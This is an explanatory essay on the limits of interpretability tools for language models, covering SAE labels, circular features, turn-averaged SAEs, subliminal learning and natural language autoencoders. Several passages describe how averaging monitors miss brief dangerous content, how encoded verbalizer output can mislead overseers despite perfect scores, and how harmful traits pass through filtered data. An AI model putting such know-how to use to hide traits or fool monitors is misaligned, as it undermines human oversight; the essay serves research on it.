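Some older simulation tests had a similar flaw. OpenAI's files for neurons in GPT-2 XL listed the five most activating passages first. A rule that used only this order achieved a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations from the labels.

The scoring models do not seem to have exploited the marks. Chen retested one of them without the clue, and its score stayed about the same. Published rankings of SAEs may also be correct. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence of a label's quality if a rule that ignores the label does better.

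Chen also tested labels on ordinary text cut at random places, so that a token's position gave no clue. Predictions from Jev, a commercial scoring model, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features' activity when it used the right labels, and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. The labels therefore contain information about the features, but a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activity. Some of the shortfall may be due to Jev rather than the labels, and the test covered only 49 features.

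### What a good score can miss

Because top examples omit weak activity, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's active range, from weakest to strongest. Its test of the label also includes passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one fires. For example, if a feature that responds only to contracts is labelled "legal text", court rulings would reveal the mistake, which random passages would rarely do.

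The usual scores also don't measure a feature's effect on the model's output. In the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 114 features that raise or lower the probability of next tokens with a particular first letter. One of them promotes tokens that begin with R, and the words it fires on may have nothing in common except that an R-word is likely to follow. The labelling procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ends each example at the active token, so the labelling model's input doesn't include the next word.

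A label may also fit only one collection of texts. Chen credits Bolukbasi and colleagues with showing, in 2021, that explanations depend on the data researchers search for top examples. For example, earlier studies had identified "reasoning features" by comparing activity on step-by-step reasoning with activity on other text, but written reasoning also contains many words like "wait" and "but". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, and inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates.

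For the remaining candidates, a language model wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and reworded pieces of reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. No candidate passed every test. The tests were strict, because a feature could fail merely for being sensitive to wording. Still, "reasoning" would have succeeded as a label on the original data, where the words and the reasoning occur together.

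### A worked example: weekdays on a circle

A label can describe a direction correctly and still miss the feature that the direction is part of. Suppose a model stores the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. A circle takes up two dimensions, so this is a distributed feature. If k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the point for day k has coordinate cos(2πk/7) along one direction and sin(2πk/7) along a perpendicular one.

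| Day | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first direction's top examples would all mention Monday, so a labelling model would label it "Monday". In a standard SAE the entries cannot be negative, so the direction would be active only on Monday, Tuesday and Sunday. If the test used only the strongest passages, the label would score perfectly. If the active passages came equally from the three days, a scoring model that followed the label would identify only a third of them. Averaging that with a perfect result on the inactive passages would give a score of (1/3 + 1)/2, or about 0.67.

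The label "Monday, and more weakly Tuesday and Sunday" would raise the score, but the direction alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, because both days give 0.62. The second direction separates them, but its top examples would mention Wednesday, so its label would be "Wednesday". Neither label would mention the circle, and a reader who saw both would have no reason to connect the two directions.

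The circle shows the order of the days, and moving two days forward is always a turn of two-sevenths of the circle, whatever the starting day. Even an SAE with seven directions, each accurately labeled with a different day, would leave out this order.

### Circles in real models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped a sparse autoencoder's directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, three groups placed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. An automatic test for features that do not split into simpler parts ranked these groups 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

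The researchers then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They moved the activation's position on the circle to another day and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

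Later work disputes how models do the calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) again found circles for days and months, this time in Llama-3.1-8B. But the model worked out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning the month circle. When the researchers copied the intermediate result from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. So even someone who knew about the circle could have been wrong about how the model reached its answer.

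In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) question whether the points between the days mean anything. They moved an early activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle in equal steps. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day shifted the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle, associated with "late" and "early", shifted it by one to two hours.

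Engels and colleagues took the slight shift of "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday as a sign that the model represents time as continuous. Gupta and colleagues found shifts of similar size with phrases such as "very rainy", and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. If so, seven labels would describe the states fairly well and mainly leave out their arrangement. The result may not apply to colour or temperature, which vary continuously.

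### How a model counts the characters in a line

The length of a line of text can take many more values than the day of the week. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths and compare the total with the width of earlier lines.

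The researchers found ten features that fire at different points along the line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths narrow down the count. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. With a single direction, the model would need either very large numbers for high counts or very small gaps between neighbouring ones, and a curve through several dimensions avoids both.

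To test whether the model uses this curve, the researchers edited its activations. In one passage with 50-character lines, the current line had reached 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the model predicted a line break. The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different count. Making this edit in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. When they erased the six dimensions instead, predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break but changed little elsewhere. These results are strong evidence that the curve represents the count.

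Each of the ten features has a simple description, such as "between 35 and 55 characters into the line", but readers would probably not guess it from the top examples, because the passages could be about anything. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) compared similar features in open models with their existing automatic labels. The labels were often plausible but missed what the features do. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B is most active about 62 characters after a line break, and one in Gemma 2 9B about 69. Plotting each feature's average activity against the character count made these patterns obvious. Such plots explain these features well, but researchers first have to guess which quantity to put on the horizontal axis.

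The way SAEs learn makes curves especially hard to recognise. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two tidy ways for an SAE to represent a curve. A small group of directions can stay active along the whole curve, like the cosine and sine of the weekday example, or each direction can cover one stretch, like the ten counting features. The SAEs they studied often mixed the two, with some directions covering very narrow stretches and others overlapping heavily. They warn that a direction examined alone may then seem meaningless or suggest a false meaning. They propose looking for groups of directions that tend to fire together or tend to fire separately. On artificial data with known curves, this recovered the right groups. A person could then look at the shape a whole group forms instead of reading its labels one by one.

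### Features that are active on much of the text

Sun and colleagues studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, the kind that the study of vision models excluded. Some of these features track position in the sentence or paragraph. Many in the early layers distinguish words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs, from words like "the" and "in". Some in the final layers promote tokens that start with a particular letter. Others near the end affect how certain the model is about the next token, and removing one pair of them made its predictions more certain, mostly through a step that rescales the activation.

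Some features change their meaning from one passage to the next. They come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, and the active member of the pair often switches when the topic changes. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To test this, the researchers pushed the model towards one member of a pair while it continued a passage. A language model then judged which member's examples the continuation resembled more. For the 11 pairs with the clearest effects, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53% to 80% when they came from elsewhere. Top examples usually come from many documents, so they would show a mixture of unrelated topics. A better label would describe the feature's role, such as "the topic under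 discussion now, as opposed to the other one".

Top examples are also a tiny sample of such a feature's activity. A feature that fires on 30% of tokens fires 30 million times in 100 million tokens of text, and the labelling model might receive 15 of those instances. For a feature that tracks position in a sentence, the most important information is how strongly it fires at each word, but the top examples show only the high end of that scale. The SAE makes this worse by splitting many scales in two. Its entries cannot be negative, so it represents the positive and negative halves with opposite directions, and each half gets its own label.

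Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of these features. They think that some of the others may be noisy mixtures of rarer features.

### What the SAE fails to rebuild

Labels for an SAE's directions cannot describe any part of an activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, one standard SAE left 15% of the variance unexplained (an FVE of 0.85).

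The unexplained part can contain information. If an SAE had only the first direction of the weekday circle, it would reconstruct Monday exactly, but it would reconstruct both Tuesday and Sunday as 0.62 times Monday. The missing part along the second direction would be 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday, so the difference between the two days would lie entirely in the reconstruction error.

Similar patterns appear in real models. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the character-count curve from the ten counting features. The rebuilt curve was close to the original but had slight kinks near each feature's direction, so part of the error depends on the count. T-Tech made a similar comparison using the features that varied most with position. The rebuilt curves nearly matched the originals in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, but there were visible gaps in GPT-2, so those features missed some information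 about position.

To find out what SAEs miss, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. The researchers had added no noise, so the unexplained 29% of the variance came entirely from real feature directions.

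A real model has no such list of true directions. Researchers can test its reconstruction error for particular kinds of structure, such as dependence on position, but any structure they do not test for will look like noise. These tests therefore give a lower limit on how much structure the error contains.

An overseer who worries about a rare feature should take the result from artificial features seriously, because SAEs seem to favour common features. But real features often occur together, while the artificial ones were independent, so the percentages may be quite different in a real model.

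### Are unlabelled directions features at all?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces directions whether or not the model has features that match them. Many directions without a good label could therefore be artefacts of the SAE, and failing to label an artefact leaves out nothing about the model.

In their main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues showed how easily artefacts can arise by giving SAEs random directions and letting training change each one only slightly. The labels for one type of SAE still scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 after normal training. For another type, FVE fell only from 0.85 to 0.79.

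Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing about language, but in the larger ones the SAE labels often scored about as well as those for trained models. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to label. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

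These experiments give more reason to distrust labels than to dismiss unlabelled directions. They show that a direction can have a good label even if the model didn't learn it. The model also uses the counting features, even though their automatic labels are often wrong. Whether a direction has a good label is therefore only weak evidence about whether the model learned or uses it.

Some unlabelled directions may be partly artefacts and partly real. Bhalla and colleagues point out that two SAEs can divide the same curve differently and rebuild it equally well. The curve would then be a property of the model, even though the individual directions depend on how each SAE happened to learn. Sun and colleagues suggest that a set of frequently active directions may cover the right part of the activation space even if none of them matches a real feature.

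Editing activations is a better test than labelling, but editing with an SAE's directions can also mislead. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs could change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others, such as the language people speak there. Normally trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, and SAEs whose directions stayed random still scored 0.57 to 0.62. A fairer test of an unlabelled direction would remove it together with the directions that tend to fire alongside it, then compare the effect with removing a random group of the same size. If only the first removal affects a particular kind of prediction, the first group probably represents something the model uses, even if nobody can name it yet.

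## How can a feature spread over hundreds of words be shown?

Most explanations of language models describe one token at a time. Heatmaps shade individual tokens, SAE labels describe which tokens activate a direction, and natural language autoencoders use a pair of language models to turn activations into text, one token position at a time. But tone, persona and correctness are properties of a whole passage.

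A letter can be condescending without containing any condescending words. If every sentence contributes a little to the tone, a correct heatmap shades the whole letter faintly and evenly. A persona can also depend on what the writer leaves out, such as apologies or exclamation marks, which a heatmap cannot highlight.

A heatmap can highlight a wrong answer, but shading cannot show the relation between the answer and the question that makes it wrong. For example, when a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, an AI assistant answered 95. The correct answer is 88. The same token, "95", would be correct if the user had asked for the highest multiple of five below 100.

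### What averaging can recover

Suppose a feature adds 0.1 to some score at every token of a condescending letter, while everything else in the text moves the score randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If this noise follows a bell curve, a token from the condescending letter scores higher than one from a neutral letter only 53% of the time, so looking at single tokens is almost useless.

Averaging the score over 400 tokens leaves the signal at 0.1. If the noise at each token is independent, its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √400, or 20, to 0.05. The signal is then twice the noise, and the condescending letter scores higher than the neutral one 92% of the time.

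Real tokens are not independent. Neighbouring tokens belong to the same phrase, and all the tokens in a letter share its subject. If the noise at any two tokens has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average over n tokens is

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

With 400 tokens and a correlation of only 0.01, the noise is 0.11, slightly larger than the signal. A longer letter would hardly help, because the noise never falls below √ρ, or 0.1. The loss is smaller if only nearby tokens are correlated. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further token, 400 tokens are equivalent to about 133 independent ones, and the signal is about 1.15 times the noise.

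An average therefore removes the details of individual words but keeps everything the tokens share, including subject, language and layout as well as tone. Separating these requires a further step.

### Turn-averaged SAEs

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use an SAE for that step. They average a model's activations over one turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. If T is the set of tokens in the turn and xₜ is the activation at token t, the average is

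x̄ = (1/|T|) Σ xₜ

An otherwise ordinary SAE is then trained to rebuild the average x̄ instead of the separate activations, minimising ‖x̄ − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt average. About 128 features describe each turn, whether it has 20 tokens or 2,000, while an ordinary SAE of the same kind would have about 128 active features for every token.

The researchers used a million conversations and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. The question about the digit 9 comes from one of the conversations. On the answer, the ordinary SAE's most active features were about digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE's features included some automatically labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts".

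These labels may overstate what the features detect. Language models often get digit puzzles wrong, so a feature that merely recognised such puzzles would have mostly wrong answers among its top examples. The labelling model, which can check the arithmetic, might then write "incorrect" in the label. A simple test would be to change the answer to 88 and see whether the features stop firing. Der and colleagues also chose this example by hand to illustrate the contrast.

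The larger comparisons used a language model as the judge. In one test, the judge read a list of feature labels and tried to pick the turn they described from ten candidates. It was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, whose labels often name distinctive words. In the other test, it read a summary of a turn and chose which of two lists of labels described the turn more completely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time, while the full paper reports 80%.

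The preference for turn-averaged features ranged from 51% to 84% with other judges and prompt formats, so it is less certain than these two figures suggest. The summaries were also biased towards general descriptions, because the model that wrote them was told not to quote or paraphrase the text. No people took part, so the results don't show whether a human reader could use these labels to predict when a feature fires.

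Turn-averaged features make long conversations easier to analyse. In one 14-turn conversation, a model went from refusing requests to complying and then to producing repetitive nonsense. Der and colleagues traced the nonsense back to a feature for prompts that try to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they applied the same procedure to the ordinary SAE, which had no feature for such prompts, it led to features for chemical names and a data format. This comparison rests on a single hand-picked conversation.

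### What the average discards

Averaging nearly erases brief events. If the score rises by 10 at a single token, which is ten times the noise, the rise is obvious in a token-by-token plot. Averaged over 400 tokens, it adds only 0.025, which is half of the remaining noise even if the tokens are independent. A safety monitor that used only averages could miss one dangerous sentence in a long, otherwise harmless reply.

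Averaging also removes most of the information about the order of events. An assistant that refuses a request and then gives in could have nearly the same average as one that starts to comply and then refuses. Some information about order remains, because the model takes earlier words into account when it computes each activation, but the average does not show which activation came first. A feature that is faintly active throughout a turn can also have the same average as one that is strongly active in a tenth of it.

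Averaging over a passage can cancel out a distributed feature. In the earlier example, the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, so a passage that mentions each day once would have its average at the centre. That average would look the same in the circle's two directions as the average of a passage that mentions no days.

Der and colleagues trained a *nested* SAE to keep both kinds of information. Half of its features are trained to rebuild the turn's average, and all of them together to rebuild each token's activation. It rebuilt single activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and also learned a feature for wrong answers in the digit puzzle. But the judge usually rated its descriptions of whole turns less complete than those from either the turn-averaged or the ordinary SAE.

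### Features that change slowly

A temporal SAE gives each token its own feature values but is trained so that some of them change slowly from one token to the next. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) reserves 20% of the features for high-level properties such as subject matter and leaves the rest for details such as grammar. The high-level features are trained to reconstruct each activation as well as they can alone, and the full set is trained to reconstruct it more exactly.

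A further term in the training objective compares neighbouring tokens. Let zₜ be the list of high-level features at token t of one passage, and let s measure how similar two such lists are. The term is

−log [ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾) ]

where j runs over all the passages in the training batch, including the token's own. The term is small when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it more than those of tokens from other passages. Without the comparison to other passages, the SAE could satisfy the objective by giving every token the same features. The full objective also includes the same comparison in the other direction.

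On Gemma 2 2B, simple classifiers were better at identifying the subject of a question, and which question a token came from, when they used the temporal SAE's features than when they used those of two other types of SAE. They identified parts of speech about equally well with all three. The temporal SAE's FVE was 0.75, compared with 0.75 and 0.76 for the others. The automatic labels of all three types scored 0.83, so the standard label score did not reflect the improvement.

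The features also suit a line graph of their activity along the text. When Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text, different lines rose and fell at the joins. Such a graph shows where a subject begins and ends, which a turn average would not. However, some features stayed active after their subject had ended. The researchers suggest that the model itself may be retaining the earlier context.

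The method assumes that high-level features are active on neighbouring tokens, but Der and colleagues observe that such features often fire at scattered positions. Sarcasm, for instance, might be apparent in only a few words of each paragraph.

### Predicting the next passage

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced *chunk-level* SAEs, which work on stretches of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average activation of a stretch, much as a turn-averaged SAE does. Cross-Chunk receives the average of one stretch and predicts the average of a neighbouring stretch in the same document. The two stretches usually share a subject but not their exact words, so this objective favours features for the subject. Joint-Chunk does both tasks, with less weight on the prediction.

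The researchers compared these with a standard SAE and a temporal one on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They sampled 1,000 features from each and had a language model judge whether each feature's strongest examples shared a meaning that no simple rule about wording could explain. About twice as many of Mean-Chunk's features passed as the standard SAE's (34.8% compared with 17.2%), but nearly two-thirds of Mean-Chunk's still failed.

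Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE. But its objective does little to preserve a property that appears in only one of the two passages, so it would probably be a poor choice for finding a single wrong answer.

### Reasoning or the word "wait"?

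Reasoning is another property that may extend over hundreds of words. In the January 2026 test described earlier, Ma and colleagues found that many supposed "reasoning features" responded to particular words. They had selected the features by cutting reasoning texts and ordinary web texts into 64-token pieces and comparing each feature's highest activity in the two kinds of piece.

They put three of a feature's most activating tokens at the beginning of an ordinary text, spread them through it, or used them to replace random words. They also inserted sequences of two or three tokens, and single tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They classified a feature as at least weakly driven by tokens if its activity rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, and counted a rise of 0.8 as a strong effect.

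The 45% to 90% reported earlier includes features with weak effects. In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and data set, 23% to 66% of the features showed a strong effect. Classifying each feature by whichever insertion method worked best also raises these figures somewhat. Still, none of the 248 features later tested with a search for counterexamples passed, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

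Sparsity may be one reason SAEs favour such cues. Ma and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the sparsity penalty shrinks each of the SAE's entries by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose a piece of reasoning adds 1 along a direction for the word "wait" and 0.1 along each of 100 other directions, which vary with the argument's phrasing. The two parts have the same sum of squares. But if the penalty subtracts 0.2 from each entry, the entry for "wait" falls to 0.8 and the other hundred fall to zero.

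The researchers' method of selecting features has a similar bias. A feature that is mildly active throughout a piece of reasoning has a low maximum activation, so it would rank below one that responds strongly to a single word. The results therefore show that a common way of finding reasoning features mostly finds features that represent something else. They leave open whether models represent reasoning internally, and Ma and colleagues accept that such a representation could be spread over many features.

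Wang and colleagues come closest to an answer. They looked for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, then rewrote test passages to remove the telltale words but keep the reasoning. For backtracking (giving up one plan and trying another), the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the standard and temporal SAEs each detected under 5%. The temporal SAE did best overall on the original passages, which suggests that it relied on those words.

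This is good evidence that averaging can reveal a feature that ordinary SAEs miss, but it covers only one of the five kinds of reasoning. The model was also reading the passages, not writing them, so a feature that activates on a story about travellers turning back at a blocked road may be unrelated to how the model revises its own plans.

### A trait hidden in a whole data set

Some patterns are too spread out to find in any single passage. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an example called *subliminal learning*, in which one model acquires a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they told GPT-4.1, the "teacher", to have a favourite animal or tree and then had it produce numbers. They trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on the numbers alone.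 When asked about its preferences, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

The effect also occurred with computer code. When the teacher was a model trained to behave badly, the student gave harmful answers, even though researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes a similar result with written reasoning, where students of well-behaved teachers did not learn the harmful behaviour.

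In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the researchers' filter did not remove every reference to the trait. Cloud replies that even the model that produced the numbers can do no better than chance at telling which ones go with a trait.

A simplified calculation shows why reading examples doesn't help. Suppose the teacher's preference raises the share of half the numbers from 0 to 999 from 50% to 55% of its output. A reply with ten numbers would then contain 5.5 of them on average instead of 5, which nobody could notice. Among 100,000 numbers, there would be about 55,000 instead of 50,000. Chance would typically shift that count by about 160, so the pattern would be unmistakable to someone who knew which numbers to count. But even that person would have no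 reason to connect the numbers with owls, because the connection exists only inside the model.

This also helps explain why the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers changes weights that also affect its other answers. If the two models started with the same weights, these changes tend to make the student more like the teacher in general. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

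### How does the trait get through?

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so making a certain number more likely also makes a certain animal more likely. Schrodi and colleagues later found that a teacher's preference still passes to the student without the entangled numbers. They traced this to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens.

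*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains what the student learns. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's activations with and without an instruction such as "You love cats". Adding the resulting direction to the activations makes the model favour cats. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction, while training on numbers from a neutral teacher did not. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. A trait spread thinly over thousands of examples can therefore become a single direction in the student, which researchers can find by averaging the student's activations over many prompts.

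*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on the training method. LoRA is a low-compute form of training that leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of the correction. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and that neither preference passed on when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the opening instructions. One student named wolves 50% of the time with the instructions used in training and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

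Their paper's title is too strong, because Hu and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA by training only the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. But the effect is clearly fragile, at least in open models. OpenAI does not publish how its training service works, so it is unclear how far this fragility extends to the GPT-4.1 experiments.

In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (2026), Long and Paulo used no teacher. They trained a small Llama model to continue lists of truly random numbers, but skipped the training step for 27% of the numbers, chosen by estimating each number's effect on the model's favourite animal. The model then named the elephant as its favourite 80% of the time, up from 17%. Skipping numbers at random made almost no difference. The skipped numbers stayed in the text, so someone who read all of the data would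 have seen only random numbers. The numbers that worked also varied between models, and even between training runs of the same model.

When a teacher did write the data, Hu and colleagues could recover the trait in words. They searched for the instruction under which the original model best predicts the numbers, because on average no instruction makes data more predictable than the one that produced it. They first tuned a list of vectors, used in place of an instruction, on the whole data set and asked the model to put them into words. They then built up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that improved the predictions most.

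The result named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A language model that saw examples from the data and a score for each of its guesses never named the animal. It produced instructions such as "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver". A short text can therefore express this trait, but finding that text took the whole data set and access to the internals of the model that wrote it.

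## Does translating activations into free text remove the limit?

The search that recovered a model's favourite animal judged each candidate instruction by how well it predicted the data. In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), one language model describes a single activation in English, and training similarly rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activation. The descriptions aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts, can run to a few hundred words instead of five, and can state relations, such as a mismatch between an answer and its question, so they could express many features that labels lose. So far, though, they convey the general subject of a text much more reliably than its details or what the model did with the text.

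### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the model they are studying. The first stays unchanged and supplies activations from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The second becomes the *verbalizer*, which receives a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, with the activation inserted in place of one word, and writes a few short paragraphs. The third becomes the *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the explanation, and a final learned step turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

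If h is the original activation, z the explanation and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average squared error:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it was never trained on such input, so the researchers begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Claude is given only the text, so its answers are guesses about what the activation contains. After this stage, the FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

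The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. A penalty keeps the writing close to the style of the warm start. The reconstructor continues to learn from the original activations. NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports 0.71 for Anthropic's public versions on text kept out of training.

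In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of the model's activation at the end of this line mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

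In a similar experiment, researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model more often gave the odd number the user had asked for. Šekrst and Geld reply that the direction added to the model's activations may work like a line in the prompt saying that even numbers will be penalised. If so, the experiment would show that the added direction affects the output, but not that the original explanation was accurate.

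### What a high FVE can hide

FVE is 1 minus the ratio of L to the error from always guessing the average activation, so it weights variation by its size rather than its importance to a reader. Suppose an activation has a part for the topic of the text, with a variance of 199, and a separate signal that is +1 when the model's answer is wrong and −1 when it is right. If wrong and right answers are equally common, the signal has a variance of 1, so the topic accounts for 99.5% of the total variance and the signal for 0.5%.

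| What the explanation conveys | FVE |
|---|---|
| The topic only | 0.995 |
| Whether the answer is wrong, but not the topic | 0.005 |
| The topic, with a random guess about the answer that the reconstructor believes | 0.99 |
| The topic, with "wrong" and "right" always swapped, and a reconstructor that has learned to swap them back | 1 |

An explanation that omits the signal scores almost perfectly. Mentioning the signal correctly adds only 0.005, and a guess that is taken as true lowers the score, so training does little to make the verbalizer mention it. At a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7, the unexplained 30% of the variance could contain 60 signals of this size.

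*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general result that the swapped words illustrate. Suppose a verbalizer uses a fixed one-to-one code to replace each text it would have written with a different one, and the reconstructor undoes the code before reading. The rebuilt activations and every score based on them stay exactly the same, but a person who takes the words at face value would read different claims. Even a perfect FVE therefore cannot guarantee that the text is true in plain English. The proof does not show whether the NLAs that researchers actually train tend to produce truer text when their FVE is higher.

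Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, warm-started a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After training, its FVE (fraction of variance explained) was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with an ordinary warm start. A language model rated 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA.

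This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of the ordinary summaries, which describes that word, reached 0.67. The false details may also have varied with the text in a way the reconstructor could learn. Training removed useless text much more easily than false text. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. They used a small model and relatively little data, so the effect could be weaker in larger NLAs.

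### What is in the missing 20 to 40%?

The part of an activation that an NLA fails to rebuild may contain things the verbalizer could have described but left out, things it could not describe, or things nobody could put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that might be unable to describe a trigger planted in it, even though other methods can detect the trigger.

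Text can certainly express some of the information that explanations leave out. FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so later explanations conveyed information that earlier ones had omitted. But a rise in FVE is a weak test of what text can express, because a verbalizer can also raise its score by quoting more of the input.

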